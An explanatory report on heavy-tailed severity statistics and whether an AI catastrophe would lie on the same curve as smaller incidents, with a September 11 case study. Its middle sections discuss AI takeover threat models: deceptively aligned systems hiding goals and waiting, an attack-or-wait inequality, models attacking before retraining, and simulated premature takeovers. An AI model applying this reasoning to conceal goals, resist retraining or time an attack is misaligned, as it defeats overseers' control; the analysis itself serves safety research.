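# How severe AI incidents are distributed, and whether a catastrophe would lie on the same curve

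## What a severity distribution is and how its tail is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, answer medical questions, trade shares and write software, and these uses have produced accidents. Most of the recorded accidents did little harm. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for example, 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents have a severity rating of negligible or minor. Some researchers nevertheless warn of a catastrophe that would kill much of humanity or leave AI systems in control of it. What can anyone infer about the chance of such a catastrophe from a record of mostly small harms?

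People who study earthquakes, wars and insurance losses have long measured past events and looked at how quickly they become rarer as size increases. If small and large events lie on one continuous curve, a record of the small ones provides information about the large ones, perhaps even about events larger than any yet seen. But it may provide almost none about the largest events if they have causes of their own.

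### Severity and the exceedance curve

Severity is the size of the harm from one event. Researchers express it in deaths, money, people affected or a score, and the choice limits what they can learn. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) counts the deaths in each attack, a number limited only by the world's population. Financial losses are often harder to observe. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studies cyber incidents that hit several organisations at once. The researchers wanted to measure the economic loss, but insurance claims show only the part between the policy's deductible and its limit. They counted victim organisations instead, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims.

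Scores are even less suited to measuring a tail. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) grades the errors of 21 language models on a scale with eight steps above zero. The scale can show how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises within those steps, but it has a top, so it cannot show anything about the far tail. Some datasets measure something other than harm. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) groups 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and plots the number of reports per incident, which measures publicity.

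The exceedance curve gives, for each event size x, the share of events at least that large, written P(X ≥ x). It starts at 1 and never rises as x increases. Its tail is the part above a chosen threshold, where the largest events lie. Analysts usually draw the curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten. The curve needs no bins, unlike a histogram, which is noisy in the tail because few events fall into each bin there.

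### Three shapes

Suppose 10,000 incidents have each cost at least $1 million. The table shows roughly how many would reach each higher cost under three invented distributions.

| Loss of at least | Thin tail | Power law | Two separated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
| $100 million | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| $1 billion | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| $10 billion | 0 | 1 | 1 |

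In the thin-tailed column the decline is exponential. Each additional $1 million divides the number of remaining events by about 2.7, so losses of $100 million are improbable enough to ignore. Human height also has a thin tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that the tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, whereas the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. City sizes are heavy-tailed. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) defines a heavy tail as one where extremely large values are more likely than under an exponential decline. The power law in the second column is the simplest heavy tail. Each tenfold increase in size removes nine events in ten, however large the events already are.

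The last column adds a single $10 billion catastrophe to the thin-tailed record. Its exceedance curve drops steeply, stays flat across the range with no events, and drops again at the catastrophe. Without that event, the record is identical to the thin-tailed one. So if a catastrophe would come from a separate mechanism, a long list of minor incidents looks the same whether a catastrophe is practically impossible or has not happened yet.

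In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls an extreme event a dragon-king if it is larger than the rest of the curve predicts and arises from an extra mechanism. One example is Paris, which is several times larger than the distribution of other French cities suggests. Sornette attributes the excess to centuries of centralised government.

### The tail index

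A power law above a threshold x_min has the exceedance curve

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^(−α).

The exponent α is called the tail index throughout this report. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. A lower index means a heavier tail. At α = 1.6, an event ten times larger is about 40 times rarer (10^1.6 ≈ 40), but at α = 0.55 it is only about 3.5 times rarer. The difference grows with size, so the chance that an event above the threshold is more than a thousand times the threshold is about 1 in 63,000 at α = 1.6 and 1 in 45 at α = 0.55.

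The tail index appeals to people worried about unprecedented events because it can be extrapolated to them. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) says that the trend among large power cuts, if extrapolated, also applies to blackouts larger than the largest so far. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the trend continues past the data.

The index also determines how reassuring a history of mild events should be. Newman shows that the size of the largest of n events typically grows in proportion to n to the power 1/α. With ten times as many events, we should expect the largest to be about 4 times larger at α = 1.6 and about 66 times larger at α = 0.55. In the second case, the worst event so far is a very poor guide to the worst event of a longer period.

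When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite because huge events are not rare enough to offset their size. Dividing the possible sizes into tenfold bands shows how this happens. At α = 1.6, each band adds about a quarter as much to the mean as the one below it, so the total converges to about 2.7 times the threshold. At α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and because there are infinitely many bands, the total grows without limit. At α = 0.55, each band adds nearly three times as much as the one below it.

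Any actual list of losses has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the model's mean is infinite, that average never becomes reliable. It may be modest in one sample and vast in the next, depending on whether the sample includes one enormous event. Real losses also cannot exceed the amount of money in the world. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, still defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the observed range of losses better. Imposing a cap makes the mean finite, but the mean may then depend heavily on where the cap is set. Such low indices are not unusual. Chen and Wang collect estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and from nuclear accidents, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses.

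### Estimating the index from a list of events

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of α that makes the observed sizes most probable. Under a power law the logarithm of that probability is n ln α − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min), plus terms that do not involve α. Here n is the number of events above the threshold and x_i is the size of each. The expression peaks where n/α equals the sum, so

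α = n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min),

with a standard error of about α/√n. Put differently, 1/α is the average logarithm of how far events exceed the threshold.

An invented example shows how imprecise an estimate of α from a short list of losses can be. The five losses are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 20 million dollars, and the threshold is 1 million. The natural logarithms of these five numbers are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 3.00, which add up to 5.66. Dividing 5 by 5.66 gives α of about 0.88, and dividing that by √5 gives a standard error of about 0.39. The estimated chance that a loss above the threshold exceeds $1 billion is 1,000 to the power −α, or about 1 in 450. Changing α by one standard error in either direction changes that chance to 1 in 29 or 1 in 6,800, a range of more than 200-fold. The largest loss accounts for over half of the sum of logarithms. Without it, α would be 1.5 and the estimated mean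 would be finite instead of infinite.

More data improve the estimate slowly. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, suggest at least 50 events as a rule of thumb for a reliable estimate. With 50 losses and the same α, the top of the range for the billion-dollar loss would still be more than five times the bottom. Henderson and colleagues had over 150 cyber events, and they refitted their curve to random resamples of those events (the bootstrap). The average waiting time for an event 100 times larger than the biggest in their data was 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years.

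Both of these uncertainties are estimated with a threshold that is either given or chosen by a routine, and choosing it is a further difficulty. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so analysts fit only the tail. Clauset and Woodard point out that this loses little when the question is about very large events, because the tail alone determines how often they occur. But a threshold that is too low includes events that do not follow the power law and biases α, while one that is too high discards scarce data. Clauset and colleagues choose the threshold that brings the fitted curve closest to the observed one. In their tests, the method needed about 1,000 events in the tail to locate the threshold well, far more than most records of disasters contain.

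### Why a straight line proves little

For a long time researchers used a simpler method. They plotted the data on logarithmic axes, saw a straight line, and concluded that the data followed a power law. The slope of that line can be wrong even when the data do follow a power law. Newman generated a million random numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, fitted a line to their histogram by least squares, and got an exponent of 2.26.

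A straight line on a log-log plot is necessary for a power law but far from sufficient, because other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a lognormal distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight. With samples of that size, their formal test could not reject the power law for any of the three.

The lognormal is the hardest alternative to distinguish from a power law. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, as tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. On logarithmic axes its exceedance curve bends steadily downward, but if the spread is wide, the bend is gentle enough to look like a straight line over a limited range. In the lognormal that Clauset and colleagues used for their sample, events above 150 are about 12 times rarer than events above 15, events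 above 1,500 are about 41 times rarer again, and events above 15,000 are about 142 times rarer still. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size would make events rarer by the same factor. A sample of 100 events of size 15 or more would include only about eight above 150 and probably none above 1,500, so the data would barely reach beyond the first tenfold increase. A power law that matched the lognormal over that first increase would put the chance of exceeding 15,000 at about 1 in 1,900, but under the lognormal it is about 1 in 72,000.

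Comparing how well the two models fit is of limited help in choosing between them. As *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) explains, the lognormal includes the power law as a limiting case as its spread grows without bound. The best-fitting lognormal can therefore never fit worse than the best-fitting power law, so a slightly better fit is only weak evidence for the lognormal. In Henderson and colleagues' cyber data, the lognormal fitted slightly but not significantly better, and they extrapolated from the power law because they wanted a worst case. That seems a reasonable choice for an insurer, but it means that the 206-year figure depends partly on a preference for caution, since the data didn't settle which model to use.

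A straight line can also come from pooling. In *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact*, Ferres and Gonçalves (2026) examined 2.1 billion movements of 4.4 million mobile-phone users in Chile before and during the COVID-19 lockdowns. They conclude that trips within a neighbourhood, a city or a region each have their own typical length and a roughly lognormal spread, and that mixing these scales produces the apparent power law researchers had reported for nearly two decades. In samples of equal size, the tails of individual users failed a power-law test 53% of the time, against 17% for tails pooled across users. The pooled power law also disappeared in samples of millions, which earlier studies were too small to show.

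A database of AI incidents mixes very different events, such as car crashes, fraud and false medical advice. If their severities fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, that would not establish that one process produces both the small harms and the large ones. Even a true power law would not identify the process, since several mechanisms can generate one. The best known is self-organized criticality, the tendency of some slowly driven systems to settle into a state where chain reactions of every size occur. Studies of AI incidents could follow the recommendations in *Avalanche-like Plasticity in Complex Concentrated Alloys* (2026), a review of sudden slips in metals, which asks researchers to report the threshold, the fitted range, the number of events and any upper cutoff, and to compare the power law with plausible alternatives.

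### Two conventions for the exponent

Published exponents follow two conventions that differ by 1. Some papers give the exponent of the exceedance curve, which is the tail index α. Others give the exponent of the probability density, which measures how concentrated events are around a particular size x. The density is the steepness of the exceedance curve, so it falls faster, as x to the power −(α + 1). Subtracting 1 from a density exponent therefore gives the tail index.

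Some researchers use α for the density exponent and others use it for the tail index. Newman and both of Clauset's papers use the density exponent, so the value of 2.4 that Clauset and Woodard give for deaths in terrorist attacks corresponds to a tail index of 1.4. Chen and Wang's α is a tail index, as is Sornette's μ. The mean is infinite when the density exponent is at most 2 or, equivalently, when the tail index is at most 1.

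Confusing the density exponent with the tail index can shift a forecast by a factor of ten for every tenfold step in size. Henderson and colleagues report a density exponent of 1.74 for cyber events, so the tail index is 0.74 and an event ten times larger is about 5.5 times rarer. Their paper states this result correctly, but the printed equation has 10 to the power −1.74 instead of −0.74, which would make the larger event 55 times rarer. Zhang and colleagues give an exponent of about 2.53 for news reports per AI incident without stating which convention they follow. An incident with ten times the coverage is 34 times rarer if that figure is a density exponent, or 340 times rarer if it is a tail index.

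## What gradual and sudden accounts of AI catastrophe predict about smaller failures

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so people who expect a particular distribution of AI harm derive it from an account of how a catastrophe would happen. In gradual accounts, AI systems fail at every stage as they become more capable and more widely used over the years. In sudden accounts, they do little damage until one system, or a group of them, can take control from humanity, and the first attempt succeeds.

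Gradual accounts lead to the single-tail hypothesis that a catastrophe would lie on the same continuous curve as smaller incidents. Sudden accounts lead to the gap hypothesis that AI harm consists of minor mishaps and catastrophe, with little in between. The accounts also disagree about warning shots, which are visible AI failures short of catastrophe that show one is possible.

### Why gradual accounts predict a continuous curve

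Suppose companies put AI systems in charge of widely different amounts of money, and a failure loses about as much as the system controls. Suppose also that for every system controlling $1 billion, ten control $100 million and a hundred control $10 million. If all of them fail equally often, a loss ten times larger is about ten times rarer, which is a tail index of 1. If operators test the bigger systems more carefully, so that each tenfold increase in the money controlled cuts the failure rate to a third, a loss ten times larger is about 30 times rarer and the index is about 1.5. Both curves are continuous, and they extend to larger losses as companies hand more decisions to AI. Some forecasters doubt that AI losses follow a power law, but a gradual account requires only that the curve be continuous.

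Even an AI that isn't hostile could cause these failures by mistake. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, imagines a military drone that mistakes paintball players for soldiers and a logistics system that sends a smallpox sample to the wrong laboratory. People who misuse AI would also cause smaller incidents. Few of them want to rule the world, but many would like to rob a vault or seize a large company. Because these goals are also easier, we should expect AI-assisted attempts at them earlier and more often.

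### Why sudden accounts predict a gap

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a sudden account in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the book's website, that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, and they argue that a system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. They also deny that damage grows in proportion to capability. In their view, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

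A failed takeover requires an AI system that is strong enough to do serious damage but too weak to win, and that tries anyway. If the range of capability between harmless and unstoppable is narrow and progress is fast, AI systems will pass through it quickly.

A system in that range may also have good reason to wait. Imagine one that cares only about eventually winning and that loses its chance for good if an attack fails. It would win with probability p if it attacked today and with probability q if it attacked later, but it has only a probability s of lasting that long with its goals intact. Attacking today is the better choice only if

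p > s × q.

If an AI system's attack would have a 1% chance of succeeding today and a 90% chance later, the system should wait unless its chance of surviving until then is below about 1.1%. It behaves well until it attacks, as a harmless system would, so its record is no reassurance about what it will do once it is stronger.

### Would failed takeovers come first?

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applies the argument from waiting to many AI systems at once. He expects the systems present during takeoff, the transition to AI far beyond human ability, to resemble one another. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing model, and those that train their own will imitate whatever worked before. If one of these models is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves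 well in training in order to pursue other goals later, the rest probably are too. They could coordinate, wait for the best moment and turn on people together. Hubinger therefore considers a warning shot for deceptive alignment unlikely, even if progress is slow and continuous.

A critic in the comments objected that this does require a jump in capability, because AI systems as a group would have to go from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a takeover. Without such a jump, the critic expected misalignment to come to light. One system might carry out a deceptive plan badly, and another that was about to be replaced by a newer model might try a plan it knew would probably fail. Researchers might also demonstrate the misalignment themselves.

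Hubinger replied that a coordinated attack is harder to bungle, and that a system loses less by being replaced if its successor will have similar goals. In the inequality above, such a successor raises s towards 1. Hubinger expected developers to notice deception in training if a system was too inept to hide it, and not to deploy that system.

Another commenter, defending Hubinger, argued that no jump is necessary. Taking over the world, deceiving people and judging one's own chances are different abilities, and all of them can improve smoothly. If AI systems become good at deception and at judging their chances before they become good at takeover, none of them will try it until it is likely to win. The commenter compared this to a mutiny. A captain who suspects the crew may get no warning, because the mutineers keep quiet until morale is low enough and enough of the crew are on their side.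 Neither the sailors' competence nor their disloyalty changes suddenly.

The critic eventually agreed that the first takeover attempt might succeed, but did not accept the same conclusion for lesser harms. People constantly deceive one another without being able to take over the world, and an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. The defender thought such a theft would usually backfire, since the company would try to recover the money and shut the system down. The theft could still make sense for a system with a short-term goal it could reach before anyone noticed.

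I find the mutiny analogy convincing only for systems that want the whole ship.

If misaligned AI systems have varied goals, some of them small and short-term, some systems might commit fraud or theft even if none would risk a failed takeover. These lesser crimes could then appear in the middle of the severity curve even if failed takeovers did not.

The critic also put numbers on the disagreement, assuming that capability does not jump and that people have not solved the problem by the time AI systems that could deliberately cause each level of damage are doing a significant amount of work.

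| Kind of warning shot | The critic's example | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that the user would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage, huge news | An AI blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| Failed attempt to take over the world | None given | 20% |

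These are one person's guesses, and the critic gave the last figure mostly because such an attempt was hard to rule out. They can't be used to estimate a tail index, because they are chances of seeing at least one event and the categories have no common unit. But they decline gradually as severity increases, with no gap in the range, as the single-tail hypothesis predicts.

The dispute was partly about what the term covers. Hubinger counted only cases where a deployed model does obvious real-world harm, while the critic also counted laboratory findings. The term's meaning still varies. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that OpenAI used it for the 2026 attack by AI agents on the model-hosting platform Hugging Face.

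### A simulation of premature attacks

The argument from waiting assumes that AI systems judge their chances well. In a post, titotal considers what happens if they don't. The post is named after a video-game player in a well-known clip who charges at the monsters while his team is still planning and gets the whole team killed.

In the basic simulation, a thousand hostile AI systems secretly prepare at the same time to defeat humanity. Each estimates how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of victory, say 80%. The true answer is ten years, and the estimates follow a bell curve centered on it with a standard deviation of two years, so most are roughly right. Each system attacks after preparing for as long as it estimated it needed.

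The date of the first attack depends only on the lowest of the thousand estimates. Over many runs, the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, and never close to ten years. The first system to attack is the most overconfident one, even though the average system is well calibrated.

In another version, developers release the systems one after another over five years, starting with the weakest, which get a head start on the others. As the models improve, the preparation that a takeover actually needs falls from ten years to one, and the standard deviation of the systems' estimates of that time falls from three years to one. In 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature.

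The result depends heavily on the number of independent estimates. With ten systems, the first attack most often comes at about 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three, the chance that none of the estimates is too low is one in eight. If all thousand systems were copies that shared a single estimate, as Hubinger's argument suggests they might, the first attack would be premature only half the time. titotal expects many systems trained in very different conditions, and counts successive versions of a model as separate systems. The simulation does not refute Hubinger's argument, because it assumes the variety that Hubinger doubts.

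If each of the thousand systems also added eight years to its estimate as a safety margin, the first attack would come after the ten-year mark in about 97% of runs. titotal concedes that some systems might be this cautious but sees no reason to expect it of all of them. A system that placed enormous value on ruling the galaxy might attack even if its chance of success were one in a million. Waiting is also dangerous for a system, because people may discover its plot or a stronger rival may appear.

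The simulation can also produce a competent first attack if takeover is so hard at first that even the overconfident systems prepare for decades. titotal spread the releases over 50 years, with the true preparation time falling from 100 years to one and the standard deviation from ten years to a tenth of a year. The early systems were still preparing when accurate and much faster ones arrived, one of which attacked first. When the initial preparation time was 70 years instead of 100, the first attack was premature again.

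These results are all dates, and the simulation has no variable for damage, so an attack six years too early could do almost no harm or could kill a million people. titotal does sketch a story in which the attacks escalate from nuisance malware to hacked cars and then to an engineered virus that kills several thousand people, but the model did not produce that sequence. The simulation gives a reason to expect failed attacks if hostile systems are numerous and varied, but no reason to expect the severity of those attacks to follow a continuous curve.

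### Reasons from 2026 to expect partial attempts

By 2026, people who expected warning shots could also point to the uneven abilities of AI models, which were expert in some fields and surprisingly weak in others. A model might be excellent at breaking into computer networks but poor at predicting how governments would respond. It could then overestimate p, its chance of winning today, and make an attempt that failed. Uneven ability also weakens the defender's argument in the exchange about mutiny, because that argument assumes an AI can judge its chances accurately before it can do serious damage.

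Companies also retrain and replace their models frequently. A model that expects new training to change its goals before it is strong enough to take over has a low s, the chance that it lasts until then with its goals intact. If s is 0.5%, waiting for a 90% chance of victory gives it only a 0.45% chance overall, so an immediate attempt with a 1% chance, such as seizing a laboratory's computers, is the better choice.

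This reasoning fails if the model expects its successors to share its goals, or believes it can influence their training so that they do. It also assumes that the model plans over long periods and cares about what happens after it is replaced. A model without long-term plans has no reason to attempt a takeover, although it can still do harm by accident or while pursuing a smaller goal.

### When crossing a threshold leaves no gap

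Even if the mechanism of an AI catastrophe is sudden, the resulting harms may form a continuous curve. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system with a single control parameter, which might stand for its computing resources, its power to act or the intensity of attacks on its safeguards. While the parameter is below a critical value, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above that value, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a different state, with a loss that depends on how far the new state is from the safe one. Because the parameter varies at random, it sometimes crosses the critical value.

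Let d be how far the parameter exceeds the critical value. In standard models of such thresholds, the new state depends on a power of d, so the loss is proportional to either d^k or d^(−k), where k is positive. Perrier's theorem does not distinguish between these cases, although they produce heavy tails for different reasons.

Suppose the loss is proportional to d^k, where d is the distance past the threshold. Enormous losses then require enormous overshoots, so the tail of the losses depends on the tail of the parameter. If overshoots have a tail index of 2, losses have a tail index of 2 when k = 1 and 1 when k = 2. If the parameter has a maximum, so does the loss. Random movement across the threshold is therefore not enough to produce a power law in this case.

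If the loss is proportional to d^(−k), where d is the distance past the threshold, the largest losses come from barely crossing it. A loss above y requires an overshoot smaller than about y^(−1/k), and the chance of an overshoot below a very small distance is proportional to that distance. Losses therefore follow a power law with a tail index of 1/k for almost any smooth distribution of the parameter, as long as values just above the threshold are possible. However, it is hard to think of an AI system that would do the most damage by barely exceeding a limit.

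Whether the curve has a gap depends on the smallest loss that crossing the threshold can cause. In Perrier's worked example, the new state is proportional to the square root of d, so a system that barely crosses the threshold lands close to where it started and does little harm. A system that goes further does more harm, so losses of every size are possible. But if any crossing carries the system to a distant state, losses below a certain size cannot occur, and the curve has a gap followed by a heavy tail. Yudkowsky and Soares describe something like this distant state when they write that humanity has essentially lost once a rogue superintelligence exists. Perrier does not fit the model to data or specify what the parameter would be in a real AI system. The model therefore shows that a sudden mechanism can produce a continuous curve, but it is not evidence that either shape is more likely.

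### How closely each account is tied to its curve

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for disasters in the supposed gap between smaller failures and an AI takeover. They say it is hard to predict whether major events will raise more alarm about AI. If a clear disaster does occur, they expect it to come from an AI much weaker than one that could take over. Their example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that decimates the population. Such an attack would be one of the worst events in history, and it would fall in that gap.

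Accidents and misuse could therefore produce AI-related harms of every size even if a takeover would be sudden. Pooled together, like the trips in the Chilean phone data, these harms might form a smooth curve, but extrapolating it would reveal little about a takeover. A fair test of the gap hypothesis would have to include only incidents in which AI systems acted against the people in charge of them. Even then, a lack of mid-sized incidents could mean either that the systems are harmless or that they are waiting for a better opportunity.

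Failures in the middle of the curve are useful only if people can learn from them. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* argues that developers can learn from any failure short of an existential one, for instance by catching AI systems trying to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful. They argue that developers cannot trace an AI's misbehaviour to its cause as engineers can with a rocket, and instead just retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. People may also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for example, companies might argue that the world needs more powerful AI for defence.

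Gradual accounts are not firmly tied to a continuous curve either. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a world in which AI systems make many decisions that no human understands. Christiano thinks a single AI could scheme against humanity but does not consider this the most likely danger. People in such a world might lose influence slowly, as each organisation delegates a little more because delegation works. None of these steps would be recorded as an incident, because there would be no date, victims or loss to record. The harm would appear as a trend in who makes decisions, and the incident record could consist of minor mishaps until people could no longer take back control.

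In its *Q&A* on an AI "warning shot" (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes loss of control with Hemingway's phrase about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." The cause of such a process builds gradually, but the incident record could still have a gap between small failures and a catastrophe.

Slow AI progress does not guarantee that people will react to the danger. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complains that discussions of "slow takeoff" often assume, without saying so, that people will have woken up to it. Whether they do depends partly on whether the harm comes in visible incidents, and a catastrophe could develop gradually without any.

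## Deaths in terrorist attacks: whether the September 11 attacks fit the curve

The al-Qaeda attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next-deadliest attack in the database that Clauset and Woodard analysed. They concluded that an event of this size was statistically unsurprising given the thousands of smaller attacks, even though it looks like a dragon-king or the isolated catastrophe of the gap hypothesis. The attacks are the clearest case of a record-breaking disaster that may belong on the same curve as smaller ones, although several statisticians have questioned the result.

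If the deadliest attack killed far more people than the second-deadliest, the gap is weaker evidence of a separate cause than it seems. When sizes follow a power law with tail index α, the chance that the largest event is at least r times as large as the second largest is r^(−α), however many events there are. For deaths in terrorist attacks, α is about 1.4, so there is about a 1 in 11 chance that the deadliest attack kills at least 5.5 times as many people as the second-deadliest.

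### Estimating the chance of an attack that large

The database lists 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. For September 11, Clauset and Woodard used the reported New York death toll of 2,749. They used five steps to estimate how likely it was that at least one attack in the period would kill that many people.

1. Remove the September 11 attacks from the list, so that the answer does not depend on the event in question. The largest remaining event is a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people in August 2007.
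2. Draw attacks at random from the remaining list, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new list is as long as the old one. Some attacks will appear in it several times and others not at all.
3. Find the threshold above which a power law comes closest to the new list, and estimate the tail index above it.
4. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more. If a single attack in the tail has a chance s of being that deadly, and the tail contains n attacks, the answer is 1 − (1 − s)^(n + 1). The added 1 makes up for the attack removed in step 1.
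5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (here 10,000) and average the answers.

The resampling in step 2 is called the bootstrap. A few very deadly attacks strongly influence the fitted tail, and the resamples show how much the result would change if chance had produced a slightly different list of attacks.

A simpler calculation, without resampling, gives a similar probability. In the database, 994 attacks killed at least ten people. A toll of 2,749 is about 275 times that threshold, so with a tail index of 1.4, the chance that any one of these attacks would kill at least that many people is about 275^(−1.4), or 1 in 2,600. The probability that at least one of the 994 would do so is then about 32%. The full procedure gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. The interval is wide partly because 15% of the resamples put the threshold at four or five deaths instead of about ten, which produced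 a heavier tail, with an index of about 1.2.

### Whether a power law is the right curve

The procedure fits a power law to any list, even one that does not follow a power law, so Clauset and Woodard also used a goodness-of-fit test. The test measures the largest vertical distance between the observed curve and the fitted one. A computer then generates many artificial lists from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures the same distance. The p-value, which is the share of artificial lists that fit worse than the real one, was 0.40, so the real data deviate from a power law no more than genuine power-law data often do. A very low p-value would have been evidence against the power law, but a high one does not show that the data follow it.

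The likelihood-ratio test compares two curves by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they give to the observed data, scaled by how much that logarithm would vary by chance. Comparing the power law with the lognormal gave −0.278, slightly in the lognormal's favour. Comparing it with the stretched exponential, whose exceedance curve falls more slowly than an exponential but eventually faster than any power law, gave 0.772, slightly in the power law's favour. If the two curves in each comparison were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large 78% of the time in the first comparison and 44% in the second. The test therefore could not distinguish between the three models, and Clauset and Woodard reported an estimate from each.

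| Tail model | Threshold | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Estimated in each resample | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law | 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 10 deaths | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 10 deaths | 11% | 6–17% |

The estimated probability varies threefold depending on the model, but every estimate is far above 1%, the level below which Clauset and Woodard would have called the event statistically unlikely. The estimates are this close partly because the September 11 toll is only about 5.5 times the next largest, and the three fitted curves don't diverge much over that range.

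A second source, the Global Terrorism Database, gave a higher estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. It lists 38,255 deadly attacks from 1970 to 2007 and uses a broader definition of terrorism. The power law did not comfortably pass the goodness-of-fit test on this data (p < 0.1). Clauset and Woodard suggest that rounded death tolls, such as 100 or 200, may explain this.

Someone could have reached a similar answer before 2001. The attacks recorded before 1998 were mostly international (attackers and targets came from different countries). The distribution of deaths in those attacks had a heavier tail, with an index of about 0.92, and implied a 48% chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 over the period.

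Such a warning would have been of little practical use to the police, because the method uses no information about places, plots or organisations and so can't predict when or where an attack will happen or who will carry it out. Spread over 40 years, a chance of 11% to 35% is between 1 in 125,000 and 1 in 34,000 per day. White (2013), one of the paper's commentators, points out that the same risk sounds ominous when stated over decades but negligible when stated per day.

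### Are attacks that kill ten people a guide to ones that kill thousands?

The *Annals of Applied Statistics* printed the paper with six comments, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, and a reply. The most damaging comment came from Reich and Porter (2013), who replaced the power law with the generalised Pareto distribution. Its exceedance curve above a threshold μ is

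P(X ≥ y) = (1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The power law is the special case σ = μξ, with a tail index of 1/ξ. Because σ can take other values, the curve can bend, whereas a power law is always straight. If ξ is negative, the curve ends at a maximum size. Reich and Porter also left out the September 11 attacks and raised the threshold in stages.

| Threshold | Attacks above it | ξ | Chance of an attack as deadly as September 11 |
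|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 853 | 0.56 | 9% |
| 50 deaths | 102 | 0.34 | 1% |
| 100 deaths | 33 | −0.03 | About 0 |

By this analysis, September 11 was an outlier. Reich and Porter compare the problem to rainfall in the southern United States, where thunderstorms produce most of the rain but tropical storms produce most of the extreme rainfall. Data on thunderstorms are therefore a questionable guide to tropical storms. Reich and Porter raise the same doubt about the attacks above the lowest threshold, asking, "Are there really 853 events that are comparable to 9/11?"

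Mohler (2013) accepts that September 11 was not an outlier but finds a similar bend among attacks with explosives. The power law predicted too many deaths for the 40 to 50 deadliest of these. This error had little effect on the fit, because the distance that the fitting routine minimises is always small at the far end of the curve. When Mohler let the line change slope at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as September 11 fell from 37% to about 4%. The evidence for the bend is modest, since Mohler picked the breaking point by eye and the bent line's better fit was significant only at the 7% level. Schoenberg (2013) proposes a power law with an exponential taper, which fits some earthquake records better than a pure power law. September 11 might be an outlier under this curve, but Schoenberg did not fit it to terrorist attacks.

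The stated intervals may also be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the procedure in six set-ups, using artificial data for which they knew the true probability. In two of the set-ups, intervals that should have contained the true probability 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time. In one of these two, the data came from a generalised Pareto distribution, and the procedure tended to set the threshold too low and estimate too heavy a tail.

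In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard answer that a flexible curve fitted above a high threshold can reflect the quirks of a few events rather than the shape of the tail. Raising the threshold also changes the sample, and statisticians have no agreed way to compare models fitted to samples of different sizes. Clauset and Woodard give the power law some priority because it was the only tail model with published mechanisms for the frequency of large attacks, but they concede that researchers still disagree about which mechanism is right, if any.

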